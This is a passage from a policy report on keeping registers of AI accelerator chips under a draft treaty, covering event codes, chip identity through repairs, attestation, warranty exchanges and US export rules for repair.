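| TO | Chip leaves for another declared site | −1 | 14 days before, then next working day |
| TI | Chip arrives from another declared site | +1 | Next working day |
| SO | Chip passes to a new owner | −1 | 14 days before, then next working day |
| DE | Inspectorate certifies destruction | −1 | Next working day |
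| OR | Chip goes out for repair, at home or abroad | None | Next working day |
| BR | Same chip comes back from repair | None | Next working day |
| ID | Repair changes the chip's identifier | None | Next working day |
| ST | Condition changes on site | None | Next 90-day update |
| MI | Chip is missing or stolen | None | 24 hours |
| FO | Staff find an unlisted chip | +1 | 24 hours |
| CO | Operator corrects an earlier entry | Depends on the error | Next working day |

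The next-working-day rule comes from the United States, where nuclear licensees must report a transfer to the NRC by the close of the next working day, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation. The IAEA gives states until 30 days after the end of the month of the transfer. Under that deadline, a chip that left on March 1 could go unreported until April 30, by which time the example site would have removed more than 800 others. The 14-day notices come from the draft treaty. They would delay every trip to a repair depot unless the inspectorate granted standing approval for named depots.

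Under the hybrid arrangement, the operator would complete the same reports by the same deadlines but keep them on site, and would send the inspectorate only their hashes and their effect on the total.

A chip in transit between two declared sites does not appear in either site's account. Cain and colleagues recommend that nuclear reporting systems match every shipment with a receipt and start an investigation if the receipt does not arrive within a set time, with a longer allowance for foreign transfers. One shipment may correspond to several receipts, or several shipments to one. Software can match chips individually by serial number, so if only 95 chips arrive in a crate of 96, the software can identify the missing one.

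### The balance

The reports allow anyone to calculate how many chips a site should have:

expected closing stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − certified destruction

Events coded BU, RX, TI and FO count as receipts, and those coded XK, TO and SO count as shipments. Moving a chip between installed, spare, faulty and in repair changes its condition but never the total. The IAEA's model reporting rules, *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use*, treat some nuclear entries the same way. An operator that moves material from one batch to another in the same area may report the change, but the entry does not count in the balance.

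Suppose the example site starts a quarter with all 100,000 chips installed and removes 1,233 for faults. By the end of the quarter, the vendor has kept 782 of these and sent 782 replacements, and the inspectorate has certified that another 40 were destroyed. The other 411 are still in the repair process. The operator has also sold 200 working chips.

100,000 + 782 − (782 + 200) − 40 = 99,760

| Condition at the end of the quarter | Chips |
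|---|---|
| Installed | 99,199 |
| Spare | 150 |
| Faulty, waiting on site | 96 |
| In repair elsewhere | 315 |
| Total | 99,760 |

Inspectors should therefore find 99,445 chips at the site, and the repair depots should be able to account for 315.

The equation deliberately has no term for losses, because one would let an operator write off any chip it wanted to hide. The nuclear rules do include a code for accidental loss, which removes the material from the accounts. A chip reported missing should stay in the expected stock, and appear as a gap, until somebody finds it or the inspectorate closes the case.

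Even when the balance is zero, some chips may be missing and an equal number unlisted. The operator should therefore calculate the balance separately for each model and then compare the serial numbers line by line.

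## Identifying a chip after parts have been replaced

Comparing serial numbers line by line works only if each number stays with the same chip. An accelerator carries several identifiers on different parts, and a repair can separate them. A register therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a repaired accelerator is one it already lists.

### The identifiers an accelerator carries

The innermost identifier is a private key, a secret number that the chip can use to sign messages and that nobody can read. Nvidia burns a different key into fuses in each H100's silicon during production, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. Anyone can check a signature using the matching public key, for which Nvidia issues a certificate. Burning a fuse is permanent, so the private key lasts as long as the silicon.

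Software can read two more identifiers, both described in Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, the command-line tool that comes with its drivers. One is a 64-bit device identifier, and the other is a longer identifier called the GPU UUID, which never changes and appears on no label. The manual's entries don't specify where either value is stored, but both are probably fixed in the silicon, and the tables below assume so.

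The board serial number identifies the circuit board under the processor, which in an H100 SXM is the module itself. Software can read this number, which is also printed with a bar code on a sticker on the board. Nvidia's (2023) guide to finding the number also describes getting it from the server's management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the main operating system does not. Some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers. The server and the baseboard that holds eight modules each have their own serial number.

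Nvidia calls the board serial "immutable" too, but that can only mean that ordinary software won't change it. The serial is printed on a sticker, which someone could forge with a label printer. The electronic copy is almost certainly in the InfoROM, a small memory on the board for settings and history. Someone with soldering equipment could replace that memory or copy another board's contents onto it.

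| Identifier | Part that carries it | How to read it | Can someone change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | Processor | Nobody can, but the chip signs with it | No |
| Device identifier and UUID | Processor (probably) | Driver software | No, if fused |
| Board serial, electronic copy | Memory on the board | Driver software or management controller | Yes, with bench equipment |
| Board serial, printed copy | Sticker | Eye or scanner | Yes, easily |
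| Baseboard serial | Baseboard | Management controller or label | Yes, with bench equipment |
| Server serial | Chassis | Label, or driver software on some systems | Yes, with bench equipment |
| Rack number | Rack | Operator's records | Yes, the operator assigns it |

Data centers already work mainly with the board serial. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page tells technicians to find a failed GPU's slot by matching its serial number or UUID, and notes that the serial number is easier to search for. A register built from existing maintenance records would therefore track boards by default. If it also covered gaming cards, it would have gaps. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user who had checked many online examples found that GeForce cards always report their serial number as unavailable. For those cards, the UUID is the only identifier that software can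 collect.

### What survives a repair

The next table compares the accelerator installed after a repair with the one removed. The comparison is inferred from where each identifier is located, because vendors don't publish one.

| Repair | Key and UUID | Board serial | Printed label | Baseboard serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, cooler or heat sink replaced | Same | Same | Same, unless it was on the replaced part | Same |
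| Power component on the board replaced | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Separate memory chips replaced (A40, gaming cards) | Same | Same | Same | None |
| Memory inside the processor package replaced (H100) | New, in practice | New, in practice | New, in practice | Same |
| Processor moved to another board | Same | New | New | Same |
| Module swapped | New | New | New | Same |
| Baseboard swapped, old modules kept | Same | Same | Same | New |
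| Baseboard swapped with its eight modules | New | New | New | New |

Even a simple repair can remove the label. On the H100 card in Nvidia's guide, the sticker is on the rear plate, so a technician who replaces the plate also removes the printed number, even though the chip is unchanged.

How memory is repaired depends on the hardware's design. A gaming card has separate memory chips around the processor, and a skilled technician can replace one. The repair may leave every identifier unchanged but still require an update to the register, because the technician can fit larger chips and the draft treaty limits total memory as well as speed. The H100's memory sits beside the processor in a sealed package. Replacing one memory stack outside a factory isn't practical, so a memory fault that a reset can't clear usually means replacing the whole module. GPU memory was the leading cause of interruptions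 in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, so module replacements, which bring new identifiers, are likely to be common at a large site.

The InfoROM is some help when the identifiers are in doubt. It records the total time the driver has run, and on Nvidia chips since the Ampere generation, nvidia-smi cannot clear the lifetime error counts. If a board that had run for 20,000 hours comes back from repair showing 300, either somebody has replaced the memory that holds its InfoROM or it is a different board.

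### How many accelerators one swap moves

In newer systems, the part that a technician replaces can hold several accelerators. The DGX GB200 is a rack with 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia's (2025) service manual for the system lists only three parts that customers may replace: power supplies, the module that manages them, and cache drives. To replace anything else, including a GPU, customers must contact Nvidia and use the part it supplies. Nvidia's list for an older system, the DGX-2, has many more parts, including memory, fans and network cards, but also no GPUs.

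The rack's GPUs sit in 18 compute trays. Each tray has two boards, and each board has two GPUs and a CPU. Swapping a board moves two GPUs, and swapping a tray moves four. If the example site had GB200 racks and Nvidia exchanged a whole tray for each of 5,000 faults a year, up to 20,000 GPUs would leave the site, 15,000 of them still working. The register needs to list every GPU on a swapped tray and mark the working ones, or the inspectorate would count all four as failed when only one was.

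### Which part should carry the identity

The draft treaty calls for serial numbers or other unique identifiers but does not specify whether a rebuilt accelerator is the same chip. A rule could plausibly tie the chip's identity to the silicon die, the board or the largest part.

The reasons to treat the die as the chip are that it does the computing, which the treaty limits, and that its key is the hardest identifier to forge. But modern accelerators often have several dies. Each Blackwell GPU joins two large ones in a single package, which the driver shows as one GPU, and AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies. Counting these dies as chips would record a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs as 144 chips, and a data center with 1,000 MI300X accelerators as having 8,000. Dies are also hard to inspect because they sit under a heat sink, and if the chip is dead, nobody can read its key or UUID.

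A board is much easier to check, because an inspector can scan its label with the power off. But some boards carry more than one GPU, and according to Nvidia's manual, those GPUs may share a serial number. The rule also gives wrong results when someone rebuilds an accelerator from salvaged parts, as independent repairers do. If they move a working processor onto a board whose processor has failed, that board's entry changes from failed to working, and the entry for the processor's old board now describes a board with no processor.

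Cheating would be easy under that rule. The example site described earlier ended a quarter with 96 faulty H100s in storage. If some still had working processors, staff could remove those, solder them to unlisted boards at a secret site and return the labelled boards to storage. Every label scan would still match the register. Sixteen such processors would reach the draft treaty's threshold.

Identifying an accelerator by its largest part works poorly, though the idea seems sensible for a car, which keeps its identity when it gets a new engine. The largest part of a module may be its heat sink, which does no computing. If the largest part is the baseboard, technicians could replace all eight modules one at a time, and the register would still show the original hardware. If size is judged by value instead of volume, the rule amounts to following the processor.

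The best rule is probably a modified version of the first, in which identity follows the processor package, the sealed unit that holds the dies and, in an H100, the memory. Each package would count as one accelerator, however many dies it contains. The register would record the board serial in a separate field, which could change during a repair. This rule handles both the two-die chip and the rebuilt board. It would need revision if a design put several independent accelerators in one package, and the register would then have to follow the vendor's definition of the product.

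The rule works for dead chips only if the operator recorded which package was on which board while both still worked. The best time to do this is when the hardware arrives, because staff can scan the label before installation and software can read the board serial and UUID at first power-on. If the operator waits until a chip fails, the label may be the only identifier left.

### When one chip becomes two sets of parts

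Suppose chip 1 has a working processor on a burnt board, and chip 2 has a dead processor on a working board. A repairer moves the working processor to chip 2's board. That leaves one working accelerator, one dead processor and one burnt board with no processor.

| Register entry | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | Package A on board A, faulty | Package A on board B, spare |
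| Chip 2 | Package B on board B, faulty | Package B, no board, faulty |
| Parts list | Empty | Board A, burnt, formerly chip 1 |

The site still has two chips on its account. Chip 1 gets an entry with the event code "ID", which marks a repair that changes an identifier. Chip 2 also needs an "ID" entry because it has lost its board, and each entry should cite the other. The register should also record the date, the repairer, where each set of parts went, and the inspectorate's permission, which the draft treaty requires for salvaging components.

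Board A needs a line on the parts list because somebody could repair it and mount an unlisted processor on it. Destroying a board should never close a chip's entry, because under the package rule only certified destruction of the package can do that. If an inspector later finds board A with an unknown processor, the processor should still count as an unlisted chip, even though the board's serial number is known.

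### Attestation

Inspectors can check a working chip without relying on labels. In device attestation, Nvidia (2025) explains, a device proves its authenticity or identity to someone else and shows that nobody has tampered with its hardware or software. The check has four steps:

1. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip measures its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and signs the measurements and the random number with its private key.
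3. The inspector checks the signature with the chip's public key and confirms that Nvidia certified that key.
4. The inspector compares the measurements with the values that Nvidia publishes for approved firmware.

The random number stops an operator from replaying an old answer, so a valid reply is strong evidence that a particular genuine chip is switched on now and running known firmware. According to Intel's documentation, a single request to its attestation service can cover up to eight Nvidia GPUs, enough for an eight-chip server, and return details for each. The 99,199 chips installed at the end of the example quarter would therefore need at least 12,400 requests.

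Attestation doesn't reveal who owns a chip or which building it is in, and it may identify a different part from the one the register tracks. According to an answer in the Nvidia forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, the H100's chain of security checks can begin in a separate chip before it reaches the processor. In a GB200 switch system, Nvidia stores the signing key inside some parts and in a separate security chip for others. If a separate chip holds the key, moving that chip to another board would move the identity too. An inspectorate should accept only keys inside the processor package as proof of an accelerator's identity, and treat the others as evidence about the board.

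The security of the key matters just as much, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer as the missing chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call for stronger protection against physical tampering, including tampering by states. On the security features built into chips, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn of unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers, and say that insecure chips may need replacing. A state that distrusts the United States might also object to an American company deciding which keys are genuine.

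A dead or unpowered chip cannot answer a challenge, because signing a message requires power, a working security processor and a connection to the server. On Titan, over a quarter of recorded failures were GPUs that the server had lost contact with, and a chip in that condition could not respond. At the end of the example quarter, 561 of the 99,760 chips on the site's account are spare, faulty or away for repair. Inspectors could test some of the 150 spares by installing them in a server, but most of the other 411 would not respond.

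Healthy chips sometimes fail to reply too. Replacing a faulty cache drive in a DGX GB200 means switching off the compute tray, which stops four GPUs from replying. Inspectors should therefore treat a missing reply as a reason to check the slot. If the register stored the date of each chip's last valid reply, inspectors would also know how long the chip had been out of contact.

### Fleet-monitoring and location software

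Nvidia gives away the software for Fleet Intelligence, an opt-in service for monitoring a customer's GPUs that it announced in December 2025 and made generally available in 2026. A small program on each server sends the inventory, temperatures, errors and other readings to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia's launch post, the service also runs attestation checks daily or on demand, but only for Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin generation. The H100 has a key, and operators can attest it through its confidential-computing features, which protect data while the chip processes it. But Fleet Intelligence will only list an H100, not check its signature, so for the example site the service would be little more than a list supplied by the operator's own servers.

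On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for US export-control audits. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the example site has. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check shipped products. One reseller with business in Malaysia said it would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

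The site names in the inventory are weak evidence of location, because the service shows whatever "compute zone" the program on the server passes to it, or marks the machine as unassigned, according to Nvidia's user guide. The service checks location independently using server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Tom's Hardware describes the result as an approximate location.

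Delay can set a limit on how far away a chip is:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second. If a signed reply returns in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers of the computer that sent the challenge. Every 10 milliseconds the chip spends signing the reply adds 1,000 kilometers to that limit. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so the method can rule out distant places but not nearby ones. It may be enough to show that a chip in Singapore has not gone to Beijing, but it could not distinguish the example site from a secret site 50 kilometers away.

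Accounts from the industry conflict on whether even this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America. O'Gara and colleagues think location checks would benefit honest owners, who could cheaply show that they still have their chips. For a treaty register, the checks would be most useful for catching chips that leave the country. People would still need to confirm which building a chip is in.

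### Labels and seals for silent chips

Inspectors have to rely on physical evidence to identify chips in storage and repair. They can start with the printed serial number, but they need some assurance that the original processor is still underneath it. A tamper-evident seal across the heat sink and the board would break if anyone removed the package. Nuclear inspectors already use seals with unique patterns, which they record before use and compare later. An inspectorate could do the same for chips and enter the seal number in the register beside the board serial number and UUID.

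Spares would take less work to check if they were kept in a sealed crate. Inspectors could test the chips in a server once, watch staff pack them, and afterwards check one seal instead of dozens of modules. The operator would report each opening, and anything it took out would need a new check. Faulty chips are harder to verify because nobody can test them before they go into the crate. A seal applied when a technician first removes the chip would at least show that the processor has stayed in place since then.

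Inspectors could choose some of the unsealed faulty chips at random and ask staff to lift the heat sinks. If 16 of the 96 in storage were missing their processors, opening 20 would give a 98% chance of finding at least one empty board. The vendor would have to agree that lifting the heat sinks did not void the warranty. A substitute package could still pass, so inspectors should compare any markings on the package with photographs from when the chip arrived.

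Seals make less sense on running hardware, because each repair would break the seal and technicians may have to open the same server again the next week. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers have yet to design and manufacture. Until they exist, attestation is the better check for installed chips, with seals for the few hundred that cannot perform it.

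## Recording a warranty return and its replacement

In a warranty exchange, the replacement often arrives before the faulty chip leaves, a practice called advance replacement. If a register is designed for one chip to leave before another arrives, it will be wrong while both are at the site. This example follows one faulty H100 and assumes that the example site's servers are DGX H100s, which Nvidia sells under its own name, and that Nvidia's support contract covers them. The commercial steps are documented practice, but the reports attached to them are proposals that use the event codes set out earlier.

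### From the fault to the vendor's approval

The operator first quarantines the server. At CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, software stops sending new jobs to a suspect server. According to CoreWeave's *Node state transitions in CKS*, the software lets current jobs finish if the severity of the fault is uncertain but ends them at once if a GPU has lost contact with its server. Many cases need only a reboot. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how engineers running thousands of GPUs reboot a server, power-cycle it or hand it over to the vendor, depending on the fault, and count strikes against servers that keep failing the same check.

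So far only the chip's condition has changed, so the operator must include an "ST" entry marked "faulty" in its next 90-day update. A cloud customer may think the chips have been replaced, because CoreWeave takes the faulty server out of the customer's cluster and supplies another. The customer then sees eight different GPUs, even if nobody has touched either machine. The company that runs the building, not its tenants, should therefore file the reports.

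CoreWeave already keeps much of the necessary information. Its *Day 1* lists server states that include Production, Triage, RMA and Ready, which correspond roughly to installed, faulty, in repair and spare. An operator could generate its reports from labels like these. But the labels apply to whole servers, so when one GPU in an eight-GPU server fails, the software would have to avoid marking the other seven as faulty.

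Staff then collect evidence for the vendor. Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage* calls for system logs and diagnostic results, and says a return usually requires a more thorough test called the field diagnostic. An older checklist for GPU cards, Nvidia's *RMA Process*, recommends swapping in a known good card and trying the suspect card in another machine to see whether the fault follows it. Those tests can leave two chips in new slots before anyone has decided that either is broken. If the register records rack positions, it should take them from the servers' software, because staff are unlikely to report every such move.

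The operator sends the logs with a support case, which gets its own number. Nvidia starts a return only after one of its engineers confirms that the contract covers the hardware and that troubleshooting has shown a return is needed. The approval is called a return material authorization (RMA), and Nvidia requires the RMA number on everything sent back. Every treaty report about the exchange should include the same number.

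Some operators have automated the repair request. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud that opens a repair ticket and fills in the diagnostic data when it diagnoses a hardware failure. Azure's software then takes the faulty machine out of use without waiting for a person to check. A copy of that ticket, with the chip's serial number added, could serve as the operator's "ST" entry.

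For a GPU in another company's server, the customer has to request the replacement from that company, according to Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support* (2025). For a Dell server, the register would therefore list Dell as the vendor. If Dell later passed the returned chip to Nvidia, that would be a further transfer with its own reports.

### The exchange and its reports

Under Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), Nvidia ships the replacement by the next business day after approval and may ship it before receiving the faulty part. An Nvidia datasheet from March 2026 still includes advance replacement in the standard contract. Customers can pay for delivery within four hours from one of more than 50 service centers. Nvidia decides whether to replace a part or the whole product. If it replaced an eight-GPU server because one GPU failed, the customer would receive eight chips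 and return eight.

Nvidia lets DGX H100 customers replace some parts themselves, but not GPUs, so an Nvidia engineer would normally replace a failed one. In one of Dell's servers, a technician slides out the GPU tray and unscrews only the failed H100.

The customer has ten days from the replacement's delivery to hand the faulty part to the carrier, in packaging that Nvidia supplies. If the customer misses that deadline, Nvidia treats the replacement as a purchase and bills the customer at the current list price. Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025) applies the same rule to networking hardware.

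The next table gives an example timetable in which the operator uses all ten days and the return journey takes five more. The vendor's depot, which would keep its own account, files some of the reports.

| Day | What happens | Report | Who files | Chips on the site's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chip fails and operator opens a case | ST (faulty) | Operator | 1 |
| 1 | Vendor approves the RMA | None | Nobody | 1 |
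| 2 | Replacement leaves the depot | SO | Depot | 1 |
| 3 | Replacement arrives | RX | Operator | 2 |
| 3 | Engineer swaps the chips | ST (installed) | Operator | 2 |
| 13 | Faulty chip leaves with the carrier | OR | Operator | 2 |
| 18 | Depot receives the faulty chip and vendor confirms it will keep it | XK for the site, BU for the depot | Operator and depot | 1 |
| Later | Vendor repairs, reissues or scraps it | ST or ID, then SO or DE | Depot | 1 |

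The "RX" entry on day 3 should give the RMA number and the faulty chip's serial number, because it cannot refer to that chip's dispatch, which is still ten days away. On day 18, the "XK" and "BU" entries need the same date. Otherwise the faulty chip would appear in two accounts or in none.

The vendor's confirmation should also give the serial number that the depot read from the chip itself. Without that check, an operator could put a dead H100 from the used market in the return box and keep the original, which might still run.

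### Two chips for one slot

The site has both the faulty chip and its replacement for up to ten days. At 13.7 removals a day, up to 137 faulty chips (13.7 × 10) would be awaiting return. If the journey back takes five days, another 68 would be with carriers and still on the site's account. For a site with 100,000 slots, the account could therefore reach about 100,205 chips. An inspector who knew only the number of slots, or who assumed that every replacement cancels a failure, would not expect the extra 205.

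The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to chips outside declared facilities, so the 137 chips do not breach it. But they would be a useful source for someone trying to build a secret cluster, because faulty chips are sometimes still usable. Oak Ridge removed thousands of Titan's GPUs that had no recorded failure, and a chip with occasional memory errors may still run well enough for a patient user. If one in eight worked, that would be 17 chips, one more than the limit. If all 137 worked, they could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 weeks, under the treaty drafters' assumptions.

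An operator with 50 unlisted chips on a shelf could also say that they were due to go back to the vendor, which would sound reasonable because the waiting pile changes every day. That claim would be much harder to sustain if each chip needed an RMA number and a replacement that inspectors could find in a server.

### When the faulty chip stays

A customer can lawfully keep the faulty chip if it misses the ten-day deadline and pays for the replacement, or if Nvidia waives the return in writing. Nvidia also sells a retention service for customers who cannot give up parts that might hold sensitive data, according to its *Value Add Support Services*. The most comprehensive version covers all components in a DGX system, according to *NVIDIA DGX Systems Support*, a guide from the reseller Scan.

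Under Dell's GPU contract, *Keep Your GPU* (2024), the customer receives a warranty replacement, keeps the failed GPU and is responsible for disposing of it. Dell covers one repair per server during the contract and limits the total to 5% of the customer's covered GPUs. If the example site used Dell servers and bought the contract for all 12,500 servers, it could keep up to 5,000 failed GPUs. It would reach that limit in about 15 months if each repair replaced one chip and failures were spread randomly across the servers.

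Dell may cancel the contract if a customer's requests greatly exceed normal failure rates, so it also has a reason to track those requests. However, the limit is more than 300 times the treaty threshold, and Dell has no role in what happens to the chip after the exchange.

Each faulty chip kept after its replacement arrives raises the site's total by one, because it stays on the account until the inspectorate certifies its destruction. The operator should mark the chip "faulty" and attach the invoice, waiver or retention contract. Customers who keep chips to protect data presumably want them destroyed anyway, so supervised destruction within a fixed period would suit most of them.

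### When the chip returns under another owner

Nvidia's terms allow it to use "new or refurbished parts or units" for repairs. The H100 that failed at the example site in March could therefore be refurbished and arrive in June as the replacement for a chip at another company's data center, possibly in another country. Exchanges across borders need further reports. If the first operator had forgotten to make its "XK" entry, both sites would be declaring the same chip.

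An inspectorate could catch this by searching all its registers for duplicate serial numbers. The search would miss a chip that was given a new board serial during repair, so the depot's "ID" entry has to link the new number to the old one. The search should also include the processor package's identifier. An "XK" entry should close only the first site's account of the chip. If the software treated the serial number as permanently retired, it would flag an honest second owner for having a chip that was supposed to be gone.

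Chips that aren't worth repairing would stay on the depot's account until their destruction is certified. If Nvidia can neither repair nor replace a product, it refunds the price. The site's total then falls by one if the vendor keeps the old chip.

### How Article V conflicts with next-day replacement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a 14-day notice rule. Under it, the vendor in the timetable above could give notice on day 1 at the earliest, so the replacement would leave on day 15 and arrive on day 16 instead of day 3. If the whole server stood idle for those extra 13 days, about 1,425 of the example site's chips (13.7 × 13 × 8), or 1.4% of the site, would be out of use at any time. This would be expensive but would not stop the site from operating.

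Returning the faulty chip is a second transfer, which also requires notice. If the operator gave that notice only when the replacement arrived, the treaty would bar the faulty chip from leaving for another 14 days. The operator would then miss Nvidia's return deadline by four days and have to pay for the replacement, around $31,000 judging by 2025 prices. Giving notice of both transfers on day 1 would avoid this.

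The draft's exceptions don't help much. The emergency exception covers only safety and security, which a failed GPU doesn't threaten. An operator might argue that a replacement is not a "planned transfer" because nobody plans a failure, but the inspectorate would still have to approve it. Article VI gives transfers between members a presumption of approval, which makes a refusal unlikely but doesn't shorten the wait. The example site alone would send the inspectorate 10,000 requests a year, two for each exchange.

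Article V's ban on salvaging or reselling components without permission is another obstacle. A depot that took a heat sink from one dead module to repair another would clearly be salvaging. It is less clear whether the ban covers a module that the vendor repairs with new parts and reissues, because the module is both a whole AI chip and a component of a server. On a strict reading, refurbishment would stop, and replacements that would have come from repaired stock would have to be newly made. The ban does have a purpose, since salvage could put a working processor on an unlisted board.

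### Making the exchange fit the treaty

The simplest remedy is a standing approval for one-for-one exchanges. The inspectorate would approve the route between a declared site and a named depot once, and exchanges on that route would then need no separate request. The replacement would have to be the same model as the failed chip, or at least have no more speed or memory. The depot would send the inspectorate both chips' serial numbers before shipping.

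The approval should also limit the number of open exchanges. An exchange is open from the replacement's arrival until the vendor confirms that it has the old chip. The example site would average 205 open exchanges on the slow timetable, so a limit of 250 would leave room for an unusually bad fortnight. If the site exceeded the limit, the ordinary 14-day rule would apply until the operator had cleared the backlog.

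The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body propose changes to its safeguard protocols, subject to a veto by members of the executive council. It isn't clear that a protocol could override a notice period written into the treaty, so it would be better to add the exception to Article V. Until that happened, the vendor could give rolling notice. Nobody can predict which chip will fail, but the example site needs about 192 replacements every two weeks, and the draft doesn't require the notice to name individual chips. The vendor could announce up to 220 replacements in advance and supply the serial numbers as it shipped them. A matching notice would cover the returns.

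Standing approval depends on declared depots. Any depot with more than 16 H100s already has to be declared, because it meets the draft's definition of a covered cluster. Depots with 16 or fewer do not, so 50 service centers with 16 chips each could hold 800 H100s outside the declared facilities. Every depot that takes part in exchanges should therefore be declared, whatever its size. Under Article V, states are also not to spread chips over more places than inspectors can monitor. An inspectorate might therefore approve only a few depots in each country, and customers in some places would probably lose the four-hour service.

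The depots are also the natural place to authorize refurbishment. The inspectorate could permit repair and the reuse of parts at named depots that record which processor package goes onto which board, and it could check their stock with the same balance it uses for a data center.

Each exchange should have a linked record that opens when the vendor approves the RMA and closes only when both chips are accounted for.

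| What happens to the faulty chip | What closes the record | Change in the site's total |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor receives and keeps it | XK, with the serial number the depot read | 0 |
| Customer misses the deadline | Invoice, with the chip marked faulty on site | +1 |
| Vendor waives the return, or customer has a retention contract | Waiver or contract, with the chip marked faulty on site | +1 |
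| Vendor refunds the price and sends no replacement | XK and proof of the refund | −1 |
| Inspectorate certifies its destruction at the site | DE | 0 |
| Carrier loses it | Nothing, until somebody finds it or the inspectorate closes the case | +1, shown as missing |

The changes are the differences between the total before the fault and the total after the exchange. If an operator filed only the "RX" entry, the record would stay open, and software could flag it after the ten days plus a reasonable time in transit. Inspectors could then concentrate on a short list of late exchanges.

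The last remedy is to keep enough working chips on site that the vendor's speed no longer matters. CoreWeave already does this with whole servers. It draws replacements from a pool of servers that have passed testing and delivers them within 20 to 40 minutes of removing a faulty server, or before removing it if the customer chooses. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of failures in AI clusters, also models spare servers that can take over when one fails.

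An operator with its own stock of spares could return the faulty chip first, and the vendor would ship the replacement only after receiving it. Nvidia uses this order for networking hardware under its limited warranty, according to its *References and Guidelines*. For an H100 with standing approval, the faulty chip might leave on day 2 and reach the depot on day 7, and the replacement might arrive on day 9. The site would need about 123 spares to cover nine days of failures, or 160 with a margin, but would have only about 27 faulty chips on hand at once.

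This would replace a pile of faulty chips with a larger stock of working ones, which are more valuable to a cheat but easier to check if they stay in sealed crates. Buying them may be the harder problem. Nvidia's on-site spares program for DGX systems is for customer-replaceable units, and the list of those units for the DGX H100 does not include GPUs. Unless Nvidia made an exception, the operator would have to keep whole servers in reserve, and 160 servers contain 1,280 H100s.

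## Declaring chips sent abroad for repair

Chips often have to be sent abroad for repair. A local service center can swap one H100 for another, but reworking a faulty module requires factory equipment, and most factories that have it are in East Asia. At the end of the example quarter, 315 of the example site's chips were out for repair, and all of them could have been abroad.

Either the home state, where the chip normally runs, or the repair state, where the depot is, could declare a chip sent abroad for repair. If both declare it, the chip is counted twice. If the home state removes it from its list and the repair state leaves it out as someone else's property, neither counts it. Failing to count chips is more dangerous than counting them twice, because a depot could build up hundreds of working chips that no state had declared.

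### US export rules on repair

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has two standing exceptions that cover many of these trips. They let companies move goods for repair without applying for a license each time.

The August 2026 eCFR text of *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets a company send one new part abroad for each faulty one, provided the original equipment was lawfully exported. The old part must then be destroyed or promptly returned. The new part may not improve the equipment's performance, which would probably rule out replacing an H100 with an H200. Companies may not use RPL to build up spares abroad, though they can replace authorized spares as customers use them.

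The rule's example of a replaceable part is a circuit board with mounted components, which describes an H100 module well. The rule excludes major subsystems, so a baseboard with eight modules may not qualify. Whole servers come under stricter terms. For many destinations, the replacement must be free apart from transport and labor. For some, it must also come within 12 months of the original shipment, or within the warranty period if that is shorter. RPL also lets a foreign customer send equipment away for repair and get it back.

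These conditions conflict with contracts that let customers keep failed chips. If a customer abroad kept the old H100 intact, the replacement would not qualify for the exception.

The other exception, TMP, covers temporary exports, including chips that an American data center sends abroad for repair. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* requires the owner to bring them back as soon as practicable, and within a year at most. An owner who needs longer must apply at least 90 days before the year ends, and the bureau can extend the limit to four years from the original export. Selling the chip abroad requires a license. An exporter can't use TMP if it knows in advance that the chip will stay abroad longer than the exception allows, so TMP apparently doesn't cover a chip that a foreign depot will keep in exchange for another.

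### Which chips and destinations the exceptions cover

BIS puts advanced AI chips such as the H100 in class 3A090, and computers and assemblies that contain them in class 4A090. For some countries, it allows only a short list of license exceptions for these classes. Both repair exceptions were on that list in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*.

| Destination | License needed in late 2026? | Repair exceptions (July 2026 text) |
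|---|---|---|
| Most US allies and close partners | Generally no | Not needed |
| Countries of security, missile or arms-embargo concern, including China | Yes | Open |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered companies if the exporter reports the shipment | Open |
| States that the US designates as supporters of terrorism | Yes | Closed, with narrow exceptions |

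The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring a license for the five named countries on November 19, 2026. It also amends the part of the regulations that contains the repair exceptions, so an exporter should check the current wording before relying on either exception.

Even where the exceptions are available, they cover only chips that reached the country lawfully, so a smuggled H100 in China doesn't qualify. The number of eligible chips may grow, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau.

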